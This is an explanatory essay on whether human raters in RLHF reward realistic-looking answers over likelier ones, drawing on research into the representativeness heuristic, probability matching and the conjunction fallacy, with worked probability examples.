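# Do human raters reward answers that look representative over answers that are likely correct?

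## What it means for an answer to look representative or to be likely correct

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the subject, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

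A model trained on human comparisons of answers learns whatever the raters tend to reward. Beginning in the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often judge how probable something is by how representative it looks, meaning how closely it resembles the typical result of the process behind it. The more representative result is usually also the more probable one, but not always. If raters go by resemblance when it isn't, language models will learn to give answers that look like real outcomes even though other answers would be right more often.

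### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater is a person who scores or compares outputs. Raters usually read a prompt with two answers side by side and mark which is better. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint for ties. Developers commonly record only which answer won, even when raters give these finer grades, and these records are called preference data. Some come from ordinary chatbot users who see two replies and click on one, but professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer and vendor agree on long, detailed instructions beforehand. Developers also use AI systems as judges, and the mix of human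 and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public.

Developers ask raters to compare answers because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. For a mathematics problem, a computer can check the results and automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Raters have to judge a forecast about next week before anyone can check it, so how the answer looks can strongly influence their judgment.

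The reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra component that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to fit it assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

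If three in four raters prefer A, a score gap of 1.1 fits their choices, because 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is 0.75. Training finds that gap by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each rater's choice. With no gap, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and the average loss is 0.69. At a gap of 1.1, the loss falls to 0.56. At a gap of 3, it rises to 0.80, because the model gives only about 5% probability to a choice that a quarter of the raters made. Lambert notes that the absolute level of the scores is arbitrary, so scores of 0 and 1.1 give the same probabilities as 10 and 11.1.

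In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Each score combines the raters' different reasons for preferring an answer. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one number. If one rater chooses an answer for its accuracy and another chooses it for its realism, the data record both choices in the same way.

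### Ten days of weather

Suppose that each of the next ten days has a 70% chance of sun, independently of the others. A rater sees two forecasts. One predicts sun on all ten days, and the other predicts sun on seven days and rain on the third, sixth and tenth.

The all-sun forecast gets 7 of the 10 days right on average. The mixed forecast gets 5.8, because each of its seven sunny calls has a 70% chance of being right and each of its three rainy calls only 30%. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, give the same calculation for a game in which players guess which of two lights will come on. Players who always guess the more common light, a strategy psychologists call maximizing, are right 70% of the time, while those who guess each light as often as it appears, called probability matching, are right 58% of the time. Koehler and James note that matching violates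 stochastic dominance, a basic principle of rational choice under which a player should never take a smaller chance of the same prize. Each rainy call in the mixed forecast does this by accepting a 30% chance of being right instead of 70%.

The all-sun forecast is also more likely than the mixed one to be right on every day. The probability of ten sunny days is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The probability of the exact mixed sequence is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.22%, so the all-sun sequence is about 12.7 times as likely.

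Yet the mixed forecast looks much more like a real ten-day spell, and with good reason, since exactly seven of the ten days will be sunny about 27% of the time, and all ten less than 3% of the time. But seven sunny days and three rainy ones can fall in 120 different orders, and the forecast is just one of them. Anyone who finds it more probable because spells like it are common is giving one order the combined probability of all 120.

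Tversky and Kahneman (1981) give a similar example with playing cards in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*. The king of hearts, ace of spades, nine of diamonds and four of clubs look more like a random draw than four cards of one suit do. But that exact hand comes up about once in 270,000 draws, while four cards of one suit come up about once in 95. Adding detail to an outcome always makes it less probable, even when the detail makes it more representative.

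### What an output can resemble

Tversky and Kahneman define representativeness as a relation between a model (such as a population, a person, a fair coin or an economy) and an instance or event associated with it. They separate several cases, because what makes a value representative of a distribution differs from what makes a sample representative of a population or an effect representative of its cause.

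An output can resemble one possible outcome, meaning that it could itself come true. "Sun on Tuesday" could come true, but a family can't have 2.4 children and a Tuesday can't be 0.7 sunny, even though both figures may be good averages. The all-sun forecast also resembles a possible outcome, though an unusual one.

A set of outputs can resemble the spread of many outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a man of average height, weight, age and income represents the population well, but a hundred such men represent it badly because they have none of its variety. Likewise, "sun" represents any one of the ten days better than "rain" does, but ten forecasts of "sun" represent the ten days together poorly. Improving each individual forecast can therefore make the whole set look less realistic.

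An output can also resemble the process that produces the outcomes. People expect a random sample to look random, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that 53 men and 47 women may seem a more representative draw than exactly 50 of each. Similarly, a ten-day forecast with rain on the last three days looks less random than one with rain on the third, sixth and tenth, though both have the same number of rainy days and the same probability. A forecaster can also copy the process, for example by spinning a wheel that is 70% sun and 30% rain once for each day. This method is right 58% of the time, no better than the mixed forecast. Fei and Dietvorst (2024), in *Prediction by Replication*, argue that people like methods that are high in replicativeness, which is how closely a method of prediction copies the process that produces the outcome.

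Reading as familiar is different from looking representative or being likely correct. "Mostly sunny, with highs in the mid-twenties and a light breeze" sounds like many other weather bulletins, whatever the weather turns out to be. A string of seven S's and three R's resembles a real run of sunny and rainy days, even though it isn't worded like a bulletin. Raters may also favour familiar wording for its own sake, which is called typicality bias. That bias concerns how probable the words are as text, so it could exist even if raters had no sense of how outcomes are distributed.

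### The best prediction depends on the penalty

"Likely correct" is easier to define than "looks representative" when a forecast is either right or wrong. When a forecast can be wrong by different amounts, we first have to decide how bad each size of error is. The rule that specifies this is called a penalty function (statisticians also call it a loss or scoring function). The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected penalty, which is the sum of each possible error's penalty multiplied by its probability.

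The best prediction depends on how errors are penalized. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, illustrates this with a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, the high ones more often than the low. Predicting the mode, or most common value, which is 5, gives the best chance of being exactly right. The median, which splits the outcomes into halves, is 4, and predicting it minimizes the average size of the error. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best prediction is the mean, 3.2, even though the generator can never produce that number. Predicting 2.5, the midpoint of the range, minimizes the largest possible error.

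*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the choice of penalty for errors can change which forecaster ranks first. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the values and predicted the true mean each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. The pessimist beat her narrowly on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a wide margin on error as a percentage of the outcome. The optimist came first on error as a percentage of the forecast. Gneiting concludes that anyone who wants a useful forecast has to disclose the scoring rule in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median. A rater who is asked only which answer is better is told neither the scoring rule nor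 the quantity to look for.

The same problem arises in the ten-day example. The all-sun forecast is better if the rater wants to know which days will be sunny, but the mixed forecast is better if the rater wants to know how many, because seven is the mean, median and mode of the number of sunny days. Koehler and James make this point about their own task, where expecting seven and three would be right if the experimenter had asked for totals.

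| | Sun every day | Seven sunny, three rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Days right, on average | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Chance that all ten days are right | 2.8% | 0.22% |
| Average miss in the number of sunny days | 3.0 | 1.1 |

So a rater who picks the mixed forecast has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers can count that choice as a preference for looking representative over being accurate only if they have decided which kind of accuracy the rater should judge by.

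### Why the best predictions vary less than outcomes

Under squared error, accuracy conflicts with realism because the most accurate predictions vary less than the outcomes when information is imperfect. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) explain in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that the less information a forecaster has, the less the predictions should vary. Predictions should vary as much as the outcomes if the forecaster has perfect information, and should all be the same value if the forecaster has no useful information.

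The exact amount follows in a few steps. The best prediction under squared error is the mean outcome given what the forecaster knows. The outcome then equals the prediction plus an error, and the error is uncorrelated with the prediction; if it were correlated, the forecaster could use the correlation to improve the prediction. The variances therefore add up: the variance of the outcomes is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors. It also follows that the correlation r between prediction and outcome equals the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the outcomes. Squaring both sides gives

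variance of the best predictions = r² × variance of the outcomes

If a barometer sorts the days of the example into two equal groups, one with an 85% chance of sun and the other with 55%, and a sunny day counts as 1 and a rainy day as 0, the best predictions are 0.85 and 0.55. These predictions have a variance of 0.0225, while the days have a variance of 0.21. The ratio is about 0.11, so r is about 0.33. Without the barometer, the best prediction is 0.7 every day, which has no variance and resembles neither a real day nor a real run of days.

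*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of an editor who reads a novel that impresses him more than 95% of similar books, and who is inclined to predict sales in the top 5%. Because sales are hard to predict, the best prediction lies between that figure and the average for such books. If his impressions had no connection with sales, he should predict the average for every manuscript. His forecasts would then all be the same, although real sales vary.

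Predictions that vary as much as the outcomes look more realistic, but they are less accurate. Stretching the best predictions away from their mean until they vary that much multiplies their expected squared error by 2 / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The error is a third larger when r is 0.5 and nearly twice as large when r is close to zero.

### The question and four answers to it

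One output may have a lower expected penalty under a stated penalty function, while another more closely resembles a possible outcome, the spread of outcomes or the process behind them. The question is whether raters choose the realistic output more often than its accuracy warrants, and whether a reward model fitted to their choices gives it a higher score as a result. The effect could be modest, with raters relying on resemblance only when answers are about equally accurate. It could also be strong enough that raters prefer the less accurate answer. For example, if three raters in four chose the mixed forecast for a user who needed to know which days to spend outdoors, the reward model would score that forecast 1.1 higher.

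There are four views of what raters do:

- Raters reward resemblance itself, because they take the likeness between an output and real outcomes as a sign that the output is good.
- People produce realistic but inferior predictions mainly because the better strategy does not occur to them, and they choose the likelier answer once they see the two together.
- Raters do care about accuracy but have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before, so they favour a good chance of being exactly right over a small average miss.
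- Raters accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of realism, and reasonably so, because a realistic output can tell them things that the most accurate one leaves out.

Evidence on these views comes from different tasks. In some, people make a prediction, such as seven sunny days and three rainy ones, while in others they judge predictions, for example by picking that forecast out of two. Preference data also consists of judgments, but of whole passages of AI-written text, where the forecast may be one sentence among many.

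## The case that people reward resemblance to real outcomes

A rater may prefer a realistic answer to a likelier one because they take realism as a sign of accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1972 that people often judge this way. They called this the representativeness heuristic (a heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives reasonable answers but sometimes badly wrong ones).

### Judging likelihood by resemblance

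In one of the 1972 problems, people read about a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 of these families, the births came in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. People then estimated how many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. If boys and girls are equally common, every order has the same probability, 1 in 64, so the best estimate is also 72. The median answer was 30. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) explained such results by saying that people judge a sequence most probable when it best represents both the proportions in the population and the randomness of the process.

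However, Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022) point out in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, a paper with three experiments and 1,136 participants, that the problem confounds resemblance with the direction of the comparison. People always start from the typical-looking order and estimate the odd-looking one, so the low estimates may not come from resemblance alone.

Kahneman and Tversky ran a test in 1973 that avoids this difficulty. They wrote a personality sketch of Tom W., a graduate student who was intelligent and orderly, with dull, mechanical writing and little sympathy for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. Another 69 people, who did not see the sketch, estimated the share of all graduate students in each field. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by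 how likely Tom was to be studying them.

The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the resemblance rankings and −0.65 with the estimated shares. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although people estimated that only 7% of students were in computer science and 20% were in humanities or education. The psychology students also had little faith in the sketch. They knew a psychologist had based it on projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous material, and their median guess was that predictions from such tests pick the right field 23% of the time.

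In another of the 1973 experiments, people read short descriptions of professionals and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belongs to an engineer should be 5.44 times as high for the second pool, which is (70/30) / (30/70). Someone who says 50% for the first pool should therefore say about 84% for the second. The average estimates were 50% for the first pool and 55% for the second.

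When people had no description, they used the proportions correctly and gave estimates of 30% and 70%. But they ignored the proportions when they read about Dick, a well-liked man of high ability whose description gave no clue to his profession. Their median estimate was then 50% for both pools.

*Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, a review of this research, argues that ignoring proportions is conceptually distinct from judging by resemblance, and that people do take such factors into account when they say how confident they are. One of Kahneman and Tversky's results fits this. They told some people that predictions of a student's field from a short sketch are right 55% of the time, and told others 27%. On average, the first group gave their top choice a 70% chance of being correct and the second gave theirs 56%, but the second group's rankings were no closer to the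 shares of students in each field. A rater could likewise doubt a vivid forecast and still rank it first, and preference data that record only the winner would not show that doubt.

### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

When people predict a number by judging resemblance, they choose the number that matches their impression. They predict a high grade for an impressive student, however weak the evidence. By the variance formula above, predictions should be closer to the average when the evidence is weak.

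Kahneman and Tversky tested this with counsellors' reports on first-year college students. One group of 37 people judged how impressive each report was compared with the reports on the rest of the class. Another 63 people predicted where each student's grades would rank in the class at the end of the year. The predictions should have varied much less than the impressions, because a good report doesn't guarantee good grades. But the standard deviation was 22.2 percentile points for impressions and 21.4 for predictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

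A further experiment shows that the kind of evidence mattered more to people than its reliability. Three groups predicted the grade averages of ten students from the same ten percentile scores, but each group had a different explanation of what the scores measured:

| What the scores measured | Standard deviation of predicted grade averages |
|---|---|
| The grades themselves | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration, on a test that varied with sleep and mood | 0.87 |
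| Sense of humour | 0.69 |

People treated scores on the unreliable concentration test almost as if they were grades, presumably because concentration sounds like academic ability. They moderated their predictions only when the evidence did not resemble the outcome, and Kahneman and Tversky judged that even those predictions were still not moderate enough.

Experienced judges made the same error in their own field. Officers on a selection board of the Israeli army predicted the final grades of successful candidates in officer training. They knew from research that the correlation between their predictions and the results was about 0.2 to 0.4, so the best predictions would have had a standard deviation 20% to 40% as large as that of the grades. In over 200 cases, their predictions had virtually the same distribution as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures, so a reader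 who checked them for realism would have found little wrong. By the earlier formula, 2 / (1 + r), predictions that vary as much as the grades have an expected squared error 43% to 67% larger than the best predictions from the same information.

### How detail makes a story seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied cases where added detail makes an outcome more representative but less probable. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the detailed version to be more probable.

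Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Their task was close to a rater's, because they saw two statements side by side and marked one.

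Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" by asking 119 others to rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. The share making the error fell to 56% when 60 students chose which statement they would bet on for a hypothetical $10. It was 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used the rating scale.

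Practising physicians made the error even on medical questions. They ranked possible symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, a very untypical symptom, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the untypical symptom. Sixty of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

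The size of the effect depends on the example. Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated one version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 people and two characters, Linda and James. They found the effect for Linda, but probably not for James.

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters judged the combination more than three times as likely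 as the suspension, even though the combination includes the suspension and so cannot be more likely. The gap was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which averaged 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who saw the event with a cause judged it more plausible than the others judged the event alone, and the others may not have thought of a cause. A rater comparing a short forecast with a detailed one could make the same mistake, and AI-written forecasts can easily include causes and intermediate steps.

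These errors also occurred when money was at stake and nobody mentioned probability. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Players picked a sequence and won $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. Two of the options were:

- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added in front. Whenever the longer one appears, the shorter one does too, so the shorter one is always at least as good a bet. But the longer sequence has a larger share of green, which is closer to the die's own share, and 88% of a separate group of 50 people ranked it as the most representative option. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

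This is strong evidence that resemblance can outweigh likelihood when people choose between outputs, because misunderstanding the word "probable" could not have caused the choice. But when Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 other students the argument for each sequence, 76% endorsed the argument for the shorter one, so many of the bettors may not have noticed that one sequence contained the other.

### Forecasts that copy the scatter

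In all these tasks, people made a few judgments without learning the results. Kahneman and Tversky observed that when people instead predict the same kind of event many times and see each result, their runs of predictions roughly match the statistical properties of the outcomes. With two possible outcomes, this is the probability matching that lowered players' accuracy by 12 percentage points in the lights game.

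Making numerical predictions resemble real outcomes means adding noise to them. Kahneman and Tversky described experiments in which people learned how one quantity relates to another and then predicted the second from the first. People gave different predictions for the same starting value on different occasions, and together their predictions roughly reproduced the scatter of the real results.

Suppose that students with a certain test score go on to get an average mark of 70, with a standard deviation of 10. Predicting 70 for each of them gives an expected squared error of 100, the variance of the marks. A forecaster who varies the predictions as much as the marks vary would produce a table that looks far more like a real class. But this variation adds another 100 to the expected squared error, because it is unrelated to the students' actual differences. Copying the spread of the marks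 doubles the expected squared error for any mean and standard deviation.

Kahneman and Tversky saw this as another case of representativeness, because the whole set of predictions resembles the whole set of outcomes. But people might also vary their answers because they are bored or looking for a pattern. And the fact that people make noisy forecasts doesn't show that they would prefer noisy forecasts from someone else.

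Asking forecasters for detail can also make them less accurate, for reasons that may have little to do with resemblance. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people predicted the results of 724 professional sports games. People who also predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would win. Kelly found that thinking about details led people to give less weight to information that predicts the winner, and ruled out fatigue and inattention as explanations. A preference for detailed forecasts could therefore reduce accuracy both when forecasters work out the details and when readers find those details convincing.

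### Choosing a random number over the best guess

Fei and Dietvorst studied how people judge methods of making predictions. They suggest two reasons why people might like a method that copies the event. First, in much of everyday life the same process leads to the same result, as when a cook follows the same recipe and gets the same dish. People also tend to overlook chance as a cause, so they may expect the same of events where it isn't true. Second, people learn by imitation from childhood, and even adults will copy pointless steps when they watch someone open a puzzle box.

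Fei's doctoral dissertation, *Impact of Mental Representation on Consumer Behaviors* (2023), gives the full account of the experiments. In the first, participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose between two methods for predicting the roll of a seven-sided die numbered 1 to 7. A perfect prediction earned 21 cents, and each unit of error cost 3 cents.

One method always guessed 4, and another guessed a random number from 1 to 7, like a roll of the die. Of the 200 people who chose between these two methods, 116 (58%) chose the random one.

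Choosing the random number slightly lowered their expected earnings. If the guess is always 4, the error is equally likely to be 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 or 3, which averages 12/7, or 1.71. With a random guess, the errors across the 49 equally likely pairs of guess and roll add up to 112, an average of 2.29. The difference of 0.57 units is worth 1.7 cents a trial. The fixed guess earns 15.9 cents on average and the random number 14.1.

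These people may have had a different idea of what makes an error bad. The table shows how often each method stays within a given error.

| Error no larger than | Always guessing 4 | Random number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 43% | 39% |
| 2 | 71% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 76% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The fixed guess is at least as good in every row and better in most of them. This is stochastic dominance, and it settles the matter for every penalty that rises with error. If L(k) is the penalty for an error of k units, the expected penalty is

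L(0) + [L(1) − L(0)] × P(error > 0) + [L(2) − L(1)] × P(error > 1) + … + [L(6) − L(5)] × P(error > 5)

Each bracket is the extra penalty for one more unit of error, so it is positive. Each probability is the same or smaller for the fixed guess, so its total must be smaller. This holds whether the brackets grow, as they do with squared error, or shrink, as they do for someone who hardly cares whether a miss is large or small. The advantage disappears only for someone who cares about nothing but exact hits. Both methods are exactly right one time in seven, so that person would be indifferent, and something else would have to explain a preference for the random number.

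Fei and Dietvorst also tested whether people just dislike a method that gives the same answer every time. They added a third method that flipped a coin and then either guessed 4 or picked a random number. Its answers vary, and its average error is 2.0. Of 203 people who chose between this method and the fully random one, 56% chose the fully random one, though a gap that small could be chance. Of 199 people who chose between the coin flip and the fixed guess, 59% chose the coin flip. Across all three pairings, 57.8% of 602 people chose the method that copied the die more closely but earned less.

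These majorities are not far above half, and the right baseline for them is unclear. The result would be 50% if everyone clicked at random, and zero if everyone worked out the payoffs and wanted the money. A mixture of the two would fall below 50%, so at least some people must have leaned towards the random number. With 200 people, however, the 58% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Participants also had little reason to do the arithmetic, since less than two cents was at stake.

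In a follow-up reported by Fei, 63% of 402 people correctly identified which number would pay best on average. In one condition that closely matched the original experiment, 128 people answered correctly, but 51 of them (39.8%) had chosen the method that copied the die more closely and paid less.

Fei and Dietvorst conclude that the preference isn't simply a failure to understand the costs. That seems right, but the result also weakens the case, since most of the people who understood the payoffs chose the better method. People answered the question about payoffs after making their choice, so some may have worked them out only when asked. In the original experiment, people also tended to think that the method they had chosen would earn more. Many of them probably mistook resemblance for a sign of accuracy, and a smaller number may have liked it for its own sake.

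### Copying the process and copying its results

A random number from 1 to 7 looks like a roll of the seven-sided die and is also produced by chance, as a roll is. To separate these two similarities, Fei and Dietvorst asked 405 people to rate five methods of predicting the die's rolls. The average errors in the table can be calculated from the numbers on each die or set of marbles.

| Method | Same action as the event | Same odds as the event | Average error |
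|---|---|---|---|
| Roll a seven-sided die | Yes | Yes | 2.29 |
| Draw from seven marbles, for 1 to 7 | No | Yes | 2.29 |
| Roll an 11-sided die with extra 3s, 4s and 5s | Yes | No | 2.10 |
| Draw from 11 marbles with extra 3s, 4s and 5s | No | No | 2.10 |
| Always guess 4 | No | No | 1.71 |

Participants rated how likely they would be to use each method on a scale from 1 to 5, and the seven-sided die scored highest. Excluding the fixed guess, methods with the same odds as the event scored about half a point higher than methods with different odds, despite being less accurate. Methods that rolled a die scored about 0.3 points higher than methods that drew marbles.

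The important comparison is between the seven-sided die and the seven marbles. Both produce the numbers 1 to 7 with equal probability, so their predictions are equally accurate and look equally like die rolls. But Fei's regression coefficients imply that people rated the die almost half a point higher. They can only have been responding to how the numbers were generated, which is why Fei and Dietvorst treat replicativeness as separate from representativeness.

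Participants only imagined the bonus, so their ratings were hypothetical. They said how likely they were to use each method before rating how closely it copied the die, and may have adjusted the second answer to fit the first. But that adjustment can't explain why they preferred the die to the marbles.

Someone rating an AI answer that predicts "5" cannot tell from the number whether it came from a die or a jar. Replicativeness can affect the rating only if the answer describes how the model reached its forecast, for example by going through a match quarter by quarter. The participants in these experiments, by contrast, chose the method before seeing any prediction.

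### Basketball, films and clothes

Dice are unusual because everyone knows exactly how they work. Fei and Dietvorst therefore ran further studies on predictions that people might actually use.

In the first of these, 403 people chose one of two real forecasting methods from the website FiveThirtyEight to predict nine professional basketball games the next day. They earned 10 cents for each game their method got right. One method used teams' past results, and the other used projections for individual players. FiveThirtyEight used the player-based method by default because it performed better.

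Half of the participants had to predict which team would win. The other half had to predict which set of players would score more points per minute on average, which is equivalent. In the first group, 27.9% chose the player-based method, compared with 41.6% in the second. The second group also rated that method as closer to the process that decides the result.

Both groups saw the same methods and descriptions, so the wording of the question must have caused the shift of almost 14 percentage points. Fei and Dietvorst attribute the shift to a change in how people pictured the game. A simpler explanation is that people may have picked the description that shared a word with the question. Either way, they were responding to a match between question and method that was unrelated to accuracy.

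In the next study, Fei and Dietvorst used a database of 946 people's ratings of 50 well-known films and 14 genres. They drew a person and a film at random, and 200 participants chose between two methods of predicting that person's rating. One method copied the rating of the person in the database who had seen the film and had the most similar tastes in genre. The other used the film's average rating in the database. Participants earned 25 cents if their method came at least as close to the real rating as the other method did. Of the participants, 71% chose the nearest match, although the average was closer 1.5 times as often.

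This choice is similar to the judgments about Tom W., because the nearest match uses specific evidence about one person, while the average is a base rate. One person's rating of one film depends partly on chance, and averaging removes most of that variation. But participants had no information about how accurate either method was, and they could reasonably think that a person with similar tastes is a good guide. The dominance argument doesn't apply here either, because the nearest match may well be exactly right more often than an average. So the 71% shows that people expect resemblance to bring accuracy, but not that they would still choose the nearest match if they knew how accurate it had been. In a later experiment with dice, Fei and Dietvorst found that feedback moved people towards more accurate methods without removing their preference for replicative ones.

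In the last study, Fei and Dietvorst wrote eight short descriptions of a clothing subscription service's recommendation system, paraphrasing those of a real company, and 802 people each read four of them. People were more willing to try a service if they thought its method was like their own way of choosing clothes. The correlation was 0.22, so perceived likeness accounted for about 5% of the variation in willingness. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how unique and how expensive the service seemed and how well people understood it. Participants saw only the descriptions, not any recommendations. A rater who reads an AI's account of how it made a forecast, before anyone knows the outcome, is in much the same position.

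## The case that people choose the likelier answer once they can compare

People who predict seven sunny days and three rainy ones may do so because they never thought of the better strategy, predicting sun every day, rather than because they prefer matching. Raters see both answers on the screen, so they might prefer the all-sun forecast even if few of them would have written it.

### Putting both strategies in front of people

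In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) asked 120 students to guess the colours of marbles drawn from a bag. The students learned that 40 draws had produced 30 green marbles and 10 red ones, then guessed the next 20 draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Of the 102 students with usable data, 46 guessed green exactly as often as they believed it came up, and only 14 guessed green every time.

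Afterwards the students read about several imaginary players of a similar game and ranked them by how much they could expect to win. Fifty students ranked the player who always guessed green above the player who matched, and 52 did the opposite. Of the 46 students who had matched, 18 now ranked always guessing green higher, while only one of the 14 who had always guessed green ranked matching higher. When 121 other students played for imaginary money, 55 ranked always guessing green higher and 66 ranked matching higher. In both groups, far more people recognised the better strategy than had used it, but about half got the comparison wrong.

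Koehler and James got a clearer result in 2010 with a physical game. They set out ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red, and hid a Canadian dollar coin under one cup in each pair, chosen by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. Of 84 students, 36 chose green all ten times and 22 chose it exactly seven times. Before anyone lifted the cups, the students read about Mike, who had chosen green every time, and John, who had chosen seven greens and three reds. A large majority said that Mike's strategy would earn more. But among the students who had chosen exactly seven greens themselves, only 9 of the 21 who answered said so, perhaps because some of the others did not want to admit a mistake to the experimenter.

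A second experiment involved 158 students. Before playing, 80 of them had to say which strategy would win more money. Of those 80, 53% then chose the more common colour every time, compared with 35% of the students who played without seeing the question first.

When all the students compared the strategies again after playing, 78% said that always choosing the more common colour would earn more, but only 66% said they would play that way next time. Koehler and James estimate that about a fifth of people recognise the better strategy and keep matching anyway. Similarly, a rater asked which answer is "better" could be saying which is more likely to be correct or which they would choose.

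In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) gave the same comparison to students who were about to predict rolls of a similar die. These students were the most like raters, because they judged the strategies before making their own predictions. The better strategy got 64% of the votes in one experiment and 74% in another.

The table combines these results. Its last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to show how much higher a reward model trained on these choices would score the better strategy.

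| Game | When people compared | Favoured always choosing the likelier colour | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, real money | After playing | 49% | 0.0 |
| Marbles, imaginary money | After playing | 45% | −0.2 |
| Cups, second experiment | After playing | 78% | 1.3 |
| Die, 50 rolls | Before playing | 64% | 0.6 |
| Die, 300 rolls | Before playing | 74% | 1.0 |

People did better in the cup and die games, where they compared two strategies, than in the marble games, where they ranked several. West and Stanovich (2003) offered students five strategies in a written problem, and about 35% chose maximizing and 35% chose matching. Comparing only two answers may therefore help people choose the likelier one, though these studies also differ in other ways.

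### Why matching comes to mind first

Koehler and James think that people automatically work out what to expect across a series of outcomes. When people hear that a die has seven green faces and three red ones, they expect seven greens in ten rolls, and then they predict green seven times and red three times. If Koehler and James are right, people should match their predictions to these proportions less when they think about one roll at a time.

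Koehler and James tested this with games in which one outcome always had a 70% chance. Some students predicted ten rounds of the same game, and others predicted one round each of ten different games, such as a wheel of fortune and a draw from a bingo cage. Strict matching occurred in 38% of students with the repeated game and 3% of those with the different games. The share who always predicted the likelier outcome was 44% with the repeated game and 70% with the different games.

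In another experiment, a question asked before the predictions made a similar difference. Of the students who first said which colour was more likely on any single roll, 48% then predicted that colour every time. Only 20% did so among students who first said how many of each colour they expected in ten rolls. None of these students played for real money, but the results suggest that raters may judge a ten-day forecast differently from a forecast for Saturday, because the ten-day forecast leads them to think about all ten days together.

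People may also misunderstand the task and think they should produce a realistic set of ten rolls, in which case seven greens and three reds is a good answer. Newell and colleagues doubt this, because they paid for each correct prediction and, in their longer experiment, reminded students of the payment after every ten rolls. Some people also favour matching in written problems, where they have no rolls to predict. But raters have no payment rule to go by, so this misunderstanding could be more common among them than among Newell's students.

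### Practice, money and ability

In the longer experiment by Newell and colleagues, some students saw the result of every roll and others saw none. The results contained no useful information, since everyone already knew how many faces of each colour the die had. Yet over the last 50 of the 300 rolls, students who saw results predicted the more common colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the others.

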